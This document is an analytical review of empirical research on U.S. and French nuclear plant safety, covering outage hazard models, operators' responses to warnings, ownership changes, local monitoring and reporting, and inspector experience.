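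The baseline can stay unknown because it cancels out. Suppose spells at three plants have each lasted 20 days, and one of them then ends in an unplanned outage. If the first plant has a relative hazard of 1 and the other two have 0.5 each, the chance that the first plant shut down is $1/(1+0.5+0.5)$, or 50%, whatever the baseline is on day 20. The researcher chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best predict which plant shuts down each time. The model doesn't need a detection equation like Feinstein's, because every outage is in the record.

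The description of a spell, $x_i$, includes the time since the last refuelling, the length of the outage just before the spell, and whether the plant was in its first year of operation. Long outages often involve major repairs, and plants tend to have more trouble just after them.

About a third of operating spells ended in a planned outage. The model counts these as evidence that the plant ran for that long without an unplanned one. This could mislead if operators who expected a problem scheduled a shutdown and called it planned. But the published averages imply that planned outages also fell, from about 3.8 per year of running in 1976–79 to 2.7 in 1986–91. Relabelling on a large scale would have raised that rate.

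### How far the risk fell, and when

Compared with 1976–79, the average hazard of an unplanned outage was 20% lower in 1980–85 (hazard ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87) and 49% lower in 1986–91 (hazard ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.56).

The second ratio, 0.51, implies that a typical plant went from about seven unplanned outages per calendar year to between three and four. The average spell in 1976–79 lasted 26.1 days, so a plant that ran for a full year would have had about 14 spells. Planned outages ended 27.4% of them, and unplanned outages ended the other 72.6%, or about 10.2 a year. Multiplying 10.2 by 0.51 gives 5.2. Plants ran for only about 70% of the year, which reduces both the 10.2 and the 5.2 by about 30%.

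| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating spells | 1,967 | 2,081 | 1,301 |
| Average length of spell, days | 26.1 | 32.9 | 53.3 |
| Unplanned outages per year of running, unadjusted | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Hazard ratio | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Outages per year of running implied by the ratio | 10.2 | 8.1 | 5.2 |

The unadjusted rate fell by 59%, compared with 49% in the model. The model adjusts for when each spell occurred in the refuelling cycle and weights every plant equally in its average.

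David and colleagues stress that the hazard fell more between the second and third periods than between the first and second. They argue that this does not look like ordinary learning, since plants usually improve quickly when new and slowly after about ten years. These plants improved faster as they entered their second decade.

The decline in the hazard accelerated only slightly. The midpoints of the first two periods are five years apart and those of the last two are six, so the hazard fell by about 4% of its original level per year and then by about 5%. A first-period ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.80, well within the confidence interval, would make the two rates equal. Even a steady decline is faster than we would expect if the plants' learning was levelling off, so the evidence still supports the argument, but less strongly.

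### The worst plants improved most

Unplanned outages became significantly less likely at 27 of the 47 plants and significantly more likely at none. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. At Palisades in Michigan, the worst plant, the hazard of an unplanned outage fell from 2.13 times the 1976–79 average to 0.89 times.

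David and colleagues see this as a sign that the reforms worked. The NRC and INPO both explicitly aimed to reduce scrams, and would probably have concentrated on the plants that had the most. The NRC's willingness to shut bad plants also gave their owners a strong reason to catch up.

But part of the contrast comes from measuring the fall in absolute terms. A plant with a high hazard has further to fall, and a change is harder to detect at a plant with few outages because there is less data. In percentage terms, the published estimates for individual plants imply that the hazard fell by an average of about 58% among the 15 riskiest plants (excluding Browns Ferry 1, which did not run in the last period) and about 40% among the 15 least risky.

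Some of the remaining gap could be regression to the mean. A plant that had bad luck in 1976–79 would probably have done better later anyway. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the low-risk plants did not get worse. However, if every plant was improving, a plant whose early good luck ran out could still improve, only by less, and the low-risk plants did improve less. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the initial differences, because the plants averaged about 30 unplanned outages each in the first period.

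The owner also seems to matter. The sample included eleven groups of reactors that shared a site and an operator. In ten of these groups, the reactors did not differ significantly in risk or in how it changed. Most reactors within a group also shared a design, but reactors of similar design under different companies varied much more. This supports the evidence from Nichols and colleagues that plants differ in lasting ways, and management is plausibly part of the explanation.

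### How operators responded to the new rules

Rust and Rothwell studied operators' decisions instead of outage rates. They used monthly records of 116 plants and compared 1975–79 with 1984–93. They left out the years in between, when the rules were unsettled and owners were installing the new equipment.

In their model, an operator decides each month whether to close the plant for good, refuel it, shut it down for the month, or run it at one of five levels of output. The operator knows how long the plant has run since refuelling and whether it has received a warning that calls for a forced outage. The NRC defines a forced outage as a shutdown or large power cut that cannot wait until the weekend. The value of choosing action $a$ in situation $x$ is this month's profit plus the value of the choices that will be open later:

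$$v_t(x,a)=\pi(x,a)+\beta\,E\left[\log\sum_{a'}e^{v_{t+1}(x',a')}\right]$$

The weight on the future, $\beta$, is 0.999 per month. The term in brackets is the value, apart from a constant, of being able to pick the best action next month, when the operator will know things about the plant that researchers cannot see. The model predicts that the operator takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{v_t(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{v_t(x,a')}}$$

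Rust and Rothwell then estimated the profits that would make the operators' actual decisions most likely. These profits include anything operators cared about, such as the fear of an accident or of an NRC shutdown, and are measured on an arbitrary scale rather than in dollars.

On that scale, they estimated that a month at full power was worth 2.93 in the later period, and they assumed the same value for the earlier one. The penalty for running at full power despite a warning rose from 3.44 before the accident to 5.89 afterwards. An operator who did this therefore had a net loss of 0.51 before the accident and 2.96 afterwards, and the later loss was slightly more than the gain from another month at full power. Operators behaved as if the penalty for ignoring a warning had become much larger.

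Plants also refuelled less often. New maintenance and surveillance requirements had lengthened refuelling outages from about 1,500 hours to about 2,000. If a plant runs for $O$ months and then refuels for $R$, it can run for at most $O/(O+R)$ of the time. With a three-month refuelling outage, that maximum is 80% if the plant runs for 12 months between refuellings and 86% if it runs for 18. The industry lengthened its planned cycles from about 12 months to about 18, as the model predicts.

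Rust and Rothwell estimate that after the accident, plants lost over 90% of the gain from staying open rather than closing immediately. They attribute the loss to higher operating costs under stricter safety rules, the expected costs of waste storage and decommissioning, and state commissions' refusal to let owners pass costs on to customers, so the estimate does not isolate the cost of inspections. Owners still had reason to keep the plants running, because they had already paid for them and closing them was expensive.

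The 90% figure depends on strong assumptions. Rust and Rothwell had to assume that the profit from full power and the cost of closing a plant were the same in both periods. They thought this made their estimate of the loss too low, since operating costs had risen. Schrimpf (2018) tried to reproduce the results in *Example*, a set of teaching notes, and the penalty for ignoring a warning grew by almost the same amount as in the original. But the payoff from full power rose from 0.36 to 1.15, which does not support the view that holding it constant was cautious. Schrimpf's version does not overturn the original, because it is simpler, with no seasonal effects and the same outage probabilities in both periods.

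The model also fits operators' decisions less well before the accident than after it. If operators refuelled every 12 months out of habit before the accident, their choices are a poor guide to what they stood to gain. The evidence is stronger for the change in how operators responded to warnings than for the fall in profits.

### Less reliable on paper, safer in practice

A plant that takes warnings more seriously may shut down more often. In this invented example, two plants receive the same number of warnings, and one in 500 of the warnings that a plant runs through leads to a serious event:

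| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings per year | 10 | 10 |
| Unplanned outages in response | 3 | 8 |
| Warnings the plant runs through | 7 | 2 |
| Serious events expected per year | 0.014 | 0.004 |

Plant B has more than twice as many unplanned outages but less than a third of the risk, ignoring the strain of the shutdowns themselves. Ranking the plants by outages would therefore wrongly make Plant B look like the riskier one.

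After 1979, forced outages became less frequent, but they took up 10.4% of plants' time in 1984–93, compared with 9.4% in 1975–79, so the average forced outage must have become much longer. Rust and Rothwell found that, for a plant six months past refuelling, a warning reduced its availability that month by 5 percentage points in the earlier period (one and a half days in a 30-day month) and by 15 points in the later one (four and a half days). They think operators were spending more time finding and fixing the cause.

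Longer outages could also mean worse faults. Plants were running longer between refuellings, and the time lost to forced outages rises sharply after about 18 months. Rust and Rothwell acknowledge that longer cycles may have offset some of the safety gain. But the difference remains when plants are compared six months into the cycle, so longer cycles cannot be the whole explanation.

The NRC data record outages, not control-room readings, so they do not show how many warnings operators overrode without losing any power. This is a concern for the results from David and colleagues, because outages would also fall if plants had become more willing to keep running despite problems.

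David and colleagues think it unlikely that greater tolerance of trouble explains the fall in the United States, where protection systems shut the reactor down automatically when readings go outside set limits. The NRC was watching those limits closely, and from 1984 plants had to report every event that activated their safety systems. The published averages support this view. Between 1976–79 and 1986–91, unplanned outages that began with a scram fell 64%, from about 7.3 to 2.6 per year of operation. Those that began with a gradual shutdown, where operators have more discretion, fell 45%. If greater tolerance were the main cause, we would expect outages that began gradually to have fallen more.

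Better instruments allowed some plants to adjust the limits and avoid needless scrams. This improved safety, since a needless scram strains the equipment as much as a necessary one, but the improvement came from the instruments.

### Was it the inspections?

David and colleagues write that their results "cannot provide a definitive answer" to how much the reforms contributed as a whole. Separating the effect of inspection from that of the other reforms is even harder, because their model includes no measure of inspection. It has one number for each plant in each period, which combines the effects of everything that changed at the plant.

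The hazard ratio of 0.51 could be the product of a 30% cut from inspection and a 27% cut from everything else, since 0.70 × 0.73 is about 0.51. It could equally come from a 49% cut from everything else and none from inspection. More outage data from the same plants would not separate these effects, because the NRC, INPO and the state commissions changed their treatment of all the plants at about the same time. Rust and Rothwell have the same problem. They treat the accident as a natural experiment, but it combines all of these changes, and they say that it is "practically impossible" to isolate the NRC's effect from trends over time.

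The timing is only weak evidence of why outages fell. Spending on new equipment peaked in 1984, and outages fell most after 1985. This fits retrofits and training, which took years to complete, better than it fits inspections quickly deterring violations. Inspections could still have worked slowly, by making plants correct the causes of their faults. Some retrofits may also have happened on time only because inspectors were checking, in which case the effects of retrofits and inspections cannot be fully separated.

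Owners also had commercial reasons to prevent outages. Together, the 27 plants with significant improvements lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned outages, which saved $48 million a year in replacement electricity. State incentive programmes further increased the cost of lost output. Plants also kept improving long after the reforms. Nuclear News (2017) shows the median reactor's output rising from about 61% of capacity in 1984–86 to 88% in 1999–2001, and attributes only some of the early rise to lessons from the accident.

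Isolating the effect of inspection requires comparing plants that received the same training, equipment and INPO visits but different increases in inspection. Neither paper makes this comparison. If, for example, unplanned outages fell from 10 to 7 a year at plants without extra inspection and from 10 to 5 at plants with it, the extra inspection would account for the difference of two outages a year.

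Comparing each plant's inspection hours with the change in its outages would be vulnerable to reverse causation. The comparison would be fair only if inspection had increased earlier at some plants than at others for reasons unrelated to their condition, such as a delay in hiring inspectors for one region.

If outages had fallen equally at foreign plants, technical progress would be a more likely explanation than American reforms. Beckjord, Golay and colleagues (1987), in *International Comparison of LWR Performance*, collected data on lost output at plants in the United States, West Germany, France, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland from 1975 to 1984, and separated forced, scheduled and regulatory losses. But the data end before most of the fall that David and colleagues found, and Beckjord and colleagues warn that the national settings differ enormously. Sturm (1994), in *Stochastic process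 analysis for nuclear power plant operations*, found major differences even within Western Europe, so the result could depend heavily on the choice of country. And comparing the United States with a country that lacked its reforms would measure the combined effect of the new training, new equipment and extra inspections.

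## Automatic shutdowns as a check on reporting in the United States and France

A plant can hardly hide an automatic shutdown, because the reactor stops supplying electricity. A smaller fault, such as a missed equipment test, enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it. Comparing the two can help researchers tell whether plants are having fewer problems or just reporting fewer.

Suppose a group of plants reports 1,000 incidents and has 100 automatic shutdowns in a year. If shutdowns rise and fall in proportion to incidents of every kind, the next year's figures could mean very different things:

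| Reported incidents | Automatic shutdowns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 100 | As many incidents as before, but plants report a 20% larger share |
| 1,200 | 120 | 20% more incidents, with the same share reported |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20% fewer incidents, but plants report a 25% larger share |

Shutdowns may not rise and fall in proportion to other incidents. A shutdown costs the owner money, so the owner may work harder to prevent shutdowns than to prevent faults that don't interrupt output. Shutdowns would then fall while other faults stayed just as common, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that plants were reporting a larger share of those faults.

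Economists have used unhideable events to study American reactors that changed owners and French plants under varying amounts of local scrutiny.

### American reactors under new owners

From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charge market prices, or transferred them to unregulated subsidiaries.

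This gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power during an outage, but a company selling at market prices loses the income. The loss is large because a nuclear plant costs only about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4.1 cents for the fossil-fuel steam plants it competes with.

Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011) found that output rose by 10 percentage points under the new owners, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, largely because refuelling outages became shorter. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with more years of data.

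Operators could have produced the extra output by neglecting safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tests whether safety suffered. The version in Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors and five measures of safety.

Hausman used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that were not. This removes the influence of anything that affected all reactors equally, including national changes in NRC inspection.

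The comparison is fair if the two groups would have followed the same trends without the sales. The timing of sales depended mostly on state electricity policy, and Hausman knew of no state that deregulated because of a poor nuclear safety record. From 1996 to 1998, before any sales, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five safety measures. But the reactors that utilities later sold produced only 70% of their design output, compared with 82% for the others, because a few plants had long outages. Some of the increase in output may therefore have been recovery from an unusually bad period.

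### Which numbers could an owner influence?

The measures of safety differ in how they are recorded. An initiating event is an unplanned shutdown or change in power, which shows up in the plant's metered output. Plants report fires and workers' radiation doses themselves, although NRC inspectors review their radiation monitoring. Escalated enforcement means NRC sanctions for more serious violations, so it depends on what inspectors find and how the agency responds.

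The table arranges four of the measures in that order. The 95% intervals follow from Hausman's estimates and standard errors:

| Measure | Who could affect the count | Change after sale | 95% interval | Change relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Hard for anyone to hide | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% |
| Average radiation dose per worker | Plant | −18% | −49% to +13% | −69% |
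| Fires | Plant | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% |
| Escalated enforcement | Mostly the NRC | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% |

The total radiation dose for all workers at a plant fell by 25%, but this estimate is so uncertain that it is also consistent with a 50% increase.

All the estimates suggest better safety, but every interval in the table includes no change. Relative to output, the falls in initiating events and enforcement are statistically significant. A reactor can't shut down unexpectedly when it is already off, so the sold reactors, which ran more, had more opportunities for trouble. The total number of events is what matters to someone living near a plant, but the rate relative to output is a better guide to how carefully the owner runs it.

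If the new owners had started hiding problems, self-reported events should have fallen more than initiating events. Fires, which are self-reported, fell 46%, while initiating events fell 17%. But the average reactor had only about one fire every 14 years, and the estimates are far too uncertain to show that the two declines differed. The comparison gives no clear sign that owners hid problems, but it would have missed a good deal of hiding.

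Hausman also tested for concealment more directly, by counting cases in which the NRC penalised a plant for withholding information. The estimated rate was 37% lower after a sale, but 81 of the reactors had no such cases, and the 95% interval runs from a 94% fall to about six times as many. The count also misses cases in which a plant withheld information without being caught.

Enforcement actions are also hard to interpret because the reactors that utilities later sold were getting worse on this measure before the sale, with actions rising by about 42% every three years relative to the other reactors. Some of the later fall may have been a recovery that would have happened under the old owners. The NRC could also have changed how closely it watched the sold plants, although Hausman saw no sign that it enforced its rules differently for them.

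### A result that depends on two years

The finding on initiating events is less certain than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found much smaller and less significant effects, and no significant effect on initiating events when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

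Those two years could matter so much for an innocent reason, which is that any improvement after a sale may have been gradual. When Hausman allowed the effect to change over time, initiating events barely changed at the time of a sale and then fell by about 13% every three years relative to the other reactors. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 removes the years when a gradual improvement would be easiest to see. But that trend was not statistically significant either, and a result can also depend on two years out of 22 by chance.

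Initiating events fell by about a third at large reactors but did not fall at small ones. Large reactors lose more income when they stop, so this fits the idea that profit motivated the improvement. But the large reactors were also mostly newer, and Hausman had too few reactors to separate the effects of size and age.

Competition therefore seems fairly unlikely to have made unplanned shutdowns and power changes much more common, though it is less certain that it made them rarer. None of the measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophic accident, and some maintenance, such as looking after spent fuel, has little effect on whether a plant can produce electricity.

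### Profit can look like inspection

Hausman's study does not estimate the effect of inspection, since it includes no measure of inspection hours and the NRC inspected both groups of plants. It is relevant to research on inspection because owners' financial incentives can affect the same outcomes.

Suppose the NRC had cut inspection by a fifth at plants with new owners, and initiating events had then fallen by 17% because those owners wanted to avoid outages. A researcher who ignored the change of ownership would conclude that less inspection makes plants safer. If the NRC had instead increased inspection, the researcher would credit inspectors with improvements the owners would have made anyway.

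Profit and inspection may also reinforce each other. In a summary for general readers, Hausman (2014) argued that safety improved partly because the NRC can shut down an unsafe plant, so even a fault that would not itself interrupt output threatens the owner's income. She warned that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant about to close, whose owner has little future profit to protect. The law also limits what owners must pay after an accident, so even the owner of a profitable plant has too little financial reason to prevent one.

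### French commissions with money but no powers

In France, one company, EDF, owned all 58 reactors at 19 sites, so ownership was not a complication. Bizet and colleagues studied differences in local monitoring from 2008 to 2015.

Since 2006, French law has required every Department (a unit of local government) with a nuclear plant to fund a local commission to monitor it. Elected officials make up at least half of each commission, alongside environmental groups, plant workers' unions and local people with relevant expertise. The members, who are unpaid, usually meet plant managers and the Nuclear Safety Authority, the national regulator, two or three times a year. The commissions hear about recent safety events, pass information to the public and sometimes hire independent experts, for example to measure radioactivity in streams. The commissions can't fine a plant or order it to change anything.

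Fourteen commissions supplied usable data, covering 50 reactors and 234 of a possible 464 reactor-years. Their budgets ranged from about €4,000 to €198,000 a year, which provided the variation needed for the analysis.

French plants must report "significant safety events", which are departures from safety standards and operating rules, usually with minor consequences. The reactors in the sample reported an average of 12.9 a year. Managers may have reasons to keep quiet about some of them, since reporting an event may force the plant to spend money on a remedy and could harm a manager whose performance is judged on the number of events. But hiding an event is also risky. In 2014, Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant after the public learned that its managers had understated an incident.

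### How a manager decides what to report

Bizet and colleagues describe this choice with a model. A plant has $E$ events in a year. The manager notices a share $\rho$ of them and reports a share $z$ of those, so the number of reports is $z\rho E$. Each report costs the manager $\alpha$. With probability $q$ the regulator inspects the plant, and each unreported event that it uncovers costs $\beta$. An inspection uncovers a share $u$ of all events, which varies by chance with density $f$. The manager chooses $E$ and $z$ to maximise

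$$B(E)-\alpha z\rho E-q\beta E\int_{z\rho}^{1}(u-z\rho)f(u)\,du$$

$B(E)$ is the manager's gain from tolerating $E$ events instead of paying to prevent them, minus private losses such as lost output. The integral starts at $z\rho$ because the manager pays a penalty only if inspectors uncover a larger share of events than the plant reported.

The manager keeps reporting until one more report costs as much as the penalty it would be likely to avoid. If $F(s)$ is the probability that an inspection uncovers no more than a share $s$ of events, that point is

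$$F(z\rho)=1-\frac{\alpha}{q\beta}$$

For a simple example, suppose an inspection is equally likely to uncover any share of events from none to all. The manager then reports a share $1-\alpha/(q\beta)$. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that the manager notices everything and prevents one more event for each 0.125 added to the average cost of an event:

| | Starting point | Hiding becomes riskier | Reporting becomes costlier |
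|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report, $\alpha$ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expected penalty, $q\beta$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of events reported | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Average cost per event | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| Events | 20 | 19 | 18.5 |
| Reports | 10 | 14.25 | 4.6 |

When hiding events becomes riskier, the plant has fewer events but reports over 40% more of them than before. The extra reports also help the regulator warn other plants and find design faults that many reactors share. When reporting becomes more burdensome, the plant again has fewer events, but it reports less than half as many as before. A public that judges plants by their number of reported incidents would favor the second change, even though it leaves the regulator with less information.

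A manager can't choose whether to report an automatic shutdown, so $z$ and $\rho$ both equal 1 and the penalty for hiding drops out of the calculation. In the model, more monitoring would change the number of shutdowns only if it changed the consequences of having one on record. If reports rise while shutdowns stay the same, the likely reason is that hiding other events has become riskier.

But this also means that shutdowns are an incomplete measure of care. A manager who fears getting caught hiding small faults may prevent more of those faults without doing anything to prevent shutdowns. Bizet and colleagues therefore used the electricity that plants lost to unexpected stops and prolonged maintenance as a separate measure of care.

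### Tax surprises that changed commission budgets

Reverse causation would distort a comparison of plants with large and small commission budgets. If commissions get more money when local people suspect a plant of hiding events, larger budgets will go with fewer reports, even if the money encourages reporting. In a simple regression, plants reported slightly fewer events when budgets were larger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

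The researchers looked for budget changes unrelated to the plant. Each Department forecasts its revenue for the coming year, and the forecast is usually wrong. A Department that collects more than it expected may later give its commission more money. The researchers used the forecast error as an instrumental variable, with a two-year lag because Departments publish their final accounts about a year late.

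The estimate divides the change in reports after a revenue surprise by the change in the commission's budget:

$$\text{effect of budget}=\frac{\text{change in reports after a surprise}}{\text{change in budget after a surprise}}$$

If a surprise led to €10,000 more for the commission and 1.3 more reports at each reactor, the effect would be 0.13 reports per €1,000. This calculation is valid only if the surprise affects reports solely through the commission's budget.

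### More reports, with an uncertain effect on care

Bizet and colleagues ran separate regressions for reports, events that plants can't hide, and lost output. These are the results from the versions that compare each reactor with itself over time and account for its age, output and days of maintenance:

| Outcome | Average per reactor-year | Change per extra €1,000 | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
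| All reported events | 12.9 | +0.132 | +1.0% |
| Automatic shutdowns | 0.81 | +0.005 | +0.6% |
| Unplanned use of safeguard systems | 0.21 | −0.028 | −13% |
| Output lost to prolonged maintenance | 4.8% | −0.01 percentage points | −0.2% |
| Output lost to unexpected stops | 3.3% | −0.03 percentage points | −1.0% |

The researchers concluded that more monitoring made managers report a larger share of events but did not make them significantly more careful. Their headline figure is a 1% increase in compliance with the reporting rules for every extra €2,000. The May 2017 draft by Bizet and colleagues instead gives the 1% as an increase in the number of events reported, which is what they measured. The €2,000 figure matches a version of the regression that does not compare each reactor with itself, in which reports rose by 0.065, or about 0.5%, per €1,000.

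Neither estimate is very precise. The 95% interval for the 0.132 estimate runs from about −0.01 to 0.28, so it barely includes zero. The interval for the 0.065 estimate excludes zero, but that estimate is more susceptible to bias from lasting differences between plants.

The comparison with automatic shutdowns can't rule out the possibility that plants reported more events because they had more events. The estimated effect on shutdowns was not statistically significant, but it was proportionally more than half as large as the effect on reports. The sample contained only about 190 shutdowns. Judging by how much shutdowns and reports vary, the standard error for shutdowns was probably around 2% of the average per €1,000. An increase of 1%, the same as for reports, is well within that margin.

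The result was the opposite for events involving safeguard systems, which protect the reactor in an emergency. Plants with better-funded commissions had significantly fewer of these events, which looks like evidence of greater care. Bizet and colleagues chose them together with the regulator because they are serious and easy for inspectors to detect. The researchers called the effect small and attributed it to a slight increase in the perceived cost of such events. But each additional €1,000 of funding goes with a drop equal to 13% of the average, so at that rate about €7,500 would eliminate the events altogether. An effect that large is hard to believe for a commission that meets a few times a year, and it casts some doubt on the instrument.

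The lost-output measures are too coarse to settle whether care increased, because a plant could prevent many small departures from its operating rules without producing noticeably more electricity. The study did not detect an increase, but it does not rule one out.

Even if events stayed the same, the extra reports could have come from managers hiding less or from staff noticing more. The researchers acknowledge they can't separate the two and suggest calling the combination transparency. Either would help the regulator learn about faults.

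The French study's result on care is compatible with Hausman's, although the paper describes the two as contradictory. Hausman studied a change in what owners earn, while the French study looked at a change in who monitored the plants. Managers might respond to lost income without responding to a local commission.

### Can the instrument bear the weight?

An instrument has to move the budget enough to be useful. A common rule is that a test statistic called the first-stage F should be at least 10. The F was 27 in the simplest regression but only 10.03 when the regression compared each reactor with itself. When the researchers used the logarithm of the budget, so that a doubling counted the same for a small commission as for a large one, most estimates that compared reactors with themselves turned negative. They explained that the logarithm left too little variation in budgets for the instrument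 to predict.

The effect also can't be the same at every budget level. At the estimated rate, going from the smallest budget to the largest would add about 26 reports per reactor per year, twice the average number that plants reported. At best, the estimate applies to modest changes in funding.

A revenue surprise could plausibly affect reports without involving the commission. A nuclear plant may be a major local taxpayer, so an investment or a change in activity there could cause the surprise. A Department with extra revenue might also spend more on other services that deal with the plant. The two-year delay makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

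There were also fewer independent budget changes than the 234 reactor-years suggest, because reactors at one site share a commission. Fourteen commissions over eight years could provide at most 112 budgets. Bizet and colleagues report robust standard errors but don't mention grouping reactors by commission, so the true uncertainty may be larger than they estimate. The missing half of the data could also affect the results. Reactor-years without budget data averaged 13.7 reports, compared with 12.9 in the sample.

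Earlier accounts of the research only partly support the result. Chabé-Ferret's 2017 slides, *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"*, describe a version that used the number of Green party candidates as the instrument and reached much the same conclusion. Agreement between such different instruments would make the result more believable. But in a conference abstract, *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, Bizet reported that larger budgets went with significantly fewer reported incidents, so the direction of the effect apparently depended on how the analysis was done.

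The main conclusion also appears in a 2020 working paper, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, which used incident data going back to 1978. According to its abstract, local monitoring and information significantly increased compliance but had little or no direct effect on safety. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2022) published an article with the same title in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*. The working paper's abstract gives no effect per euro, so the 1% per €2,000 is best treated as a 2017 estimate.

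### From French volunteers to NRC inspectors

The French study provides some evidence that outsiders can influence what a plant discloses even when they can't punish it. The commissions had this effect on plants that were already under ordinary regulation. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, the safety authority inspected the company's nuclear facilities 513 times that year. The study can't be used to predict what a commission would achieve without a regulator, or what would happen if the regulator inspected less.

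NRC inspectors have far more access and power than the French commissions, so they may increase care as well as reporting. The lack of a detectable effect on care in France is therefore a poor reason to expect none in the United States.

But inspectors' powers could also discourage reporting. In the model, an inspector who is more likely to uncover a hidden fault raises $q$, which encourages the manager to report it. An inspector who responds to a reported fault with a bad grade and more inspection raises $\alpha$, which discourages reporting. The net effect depends on which changes more. The NRC's practice of giving plants credit for problems that their own staff identify lowers $\alpha$ and could increase reporting even without more inspection.

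Public pressure may also work differently from official inspection. Bizet and colleagues examined whether the commissions influenced managers mainly through publicity or through closer examination of the plants. Each additional independent study a commission had ordered since 2000 was associated with about 1.6 more reports per reactor per year. The estimate fell to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for reactor design. This hints that expert scrutiny matters, but the evidence is too weak to say how much.

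Repeating the comparison will become harder as automatic shutdowns become rarer. EDF's entire fleet had 15 in 2022, after the annual number fell by a factor of four over 20 years. At 15 shutdowns a year, researchers who increased monitoring at half the fleet and compared it with the other half would need nearly 50 years for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in shutdowns.

An American study could compare scrams with the event reports that plants must send to the NRC, and pool data from more reactors. It would still need a source of variation in inspection effort comparable to the French tax surprises.

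## Resident inspectors' experience and emergency training scores

The NRC periodically replaces the resident inspectors at each plant. When a newcomer replaces a veteran, the plant may get the same hours of inspection from someone who notices less. Researchers can therefore study the effect of who inspects a plant, even where the amount of inspection barely changes.

Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, compared inspectors' experience with how well plant employees were trained for emergencies. Their 2025 revision, under the same title, estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raises emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, and valued this at about $1.2 billion a year for the industry. That value looks far too high for such a small improvement, and experience may not have caused the improvement.

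### Two versions of the finding

The study covers all US nuclear plants and includes each plant's distance from the NRC regional office that oversees it. Resident inspectors work at the plant but report to that office. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2021) counted about 148 residents at 67 facilities in October 2013.

In the April 2024 version, Amore and colleagues emphasised that distant plants had more safety incidents and employees who were less prepared for emergencies. They attributed this partly to the NRC assigning less experienced inspectors to these plants, which they wrote "leads to a decline in employees' emergency training".

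The abstract of the October 2025 version leaves out the incidents and starts with the assignment of inspectors, which makes its claim narrower and easier to defend. Distant plants could differ from nearby ones in many ways, and inspectors' experience may explain only a small part of the gap. Suppose training scores are 1.5 points lower at distant plants, where inspectors have half as much experience. At 0.3 points per doubling of experience, experience would account for a fifth of the gap.

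The finding about incidents is also hard to interpret because a plant's distance from its regional office partly reflects which region it is in. The NRC's western region covers a huge area, so many of its plants are far from its Texas office. GAO found that this region also recorded far more low-level findings per reactor than the Southeast. That was probably in part because its inspectors were stricter. If the incidents include problems that inspectors write up, distant plants could have more recorded incidents without being less safe.

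A 1994 reorganisation of the NRC could help test whether distance itself matters. The agency merged its California-based region into the one based in Texas, which put the regional office much farther from west coast plants. But the merger affected only a handful of plants, and the NRC's current performance indicators did not exist yet.

### How a plant marks its own drills

The score in the study is probably the NRC's drill and exercise performance indicator, or something close to it. In an emergency drill, plant staff have to classify the emergency by severity, notify state and local authorities, and recommend how to protect the public, for example by evacuating an area. The indicator is the percentage of these tasks that staff completed accurately and on time over the past eight quarters.

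(Another NRC indicator tracks how many key emergency staff have recently taken part in a drill. If Amore and colleagues used that one, their result would be about attendance and would say even less about skill.)

The plant's owner assigns the scores, using criteria from an industry guideline. A notification, for example, counts as on time if the authorities learn the severity of the emergency within 15 minutes of the plant declaring it. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) sets out how inspectors check the scores at the large exercise each plant holds every two years. Inspectors watch the exercise, collect the forms that staff filled in, and make their own list of weaknesses. They keep the list confidential until the plant has finished its own critique and senior managers have reviewed it. They then discuss the differences and check the score the plant reported.

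Inspectors also look for ways an exercise could make staff appear better than they are. The people running it might prompt a participant who is about to make a mistake, or reuse a scenario the same staff had recently practised. Prompting can be a reason to fail a task, and if reusing a scenario spoils the test, the NRC may ask the plant to repeat the exercise.

Because the plant doesn't see the inspectors' list until later, the two sides search for the same weaknesses nearly independently, which is rare in nuclear inspection. Suppose the plant lists 12 weaknesses and the inspectors list 10, with 8 on both lists. The plant found 8 of the inspectors' 10, which suggests it finds 80% of all weaknesses. If so, there were 15 in total, including one that neither side found. The true number is probably higher, because obvious weaknesses tend to end up on both lists, which makes the estimated detection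 rate too high.

The NRC budgets 80 to 85 hours for this inspection. The indicator also includes results from other drills in the two-year period. Those drills get less outside scrutiny, so the score depends heavily on how strictly plants grade themselves.

### What 0.3 points amounts to

Scores are usually close to the maximum. The NRC has traditionally graded plants green if they get at least 90% of the tasks right, and GAO found that very few indicator readings of any kind fall outside the green band.

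At a plant that scores 96%, an extra 0.3 points means one more correct task in every 333. Failures fall by 7.5%, from 4 to 3.7 per 100 tasks. If this reflected better skills, it would be a modest but real gain, since a late or wrong notification could delay an evacuation.

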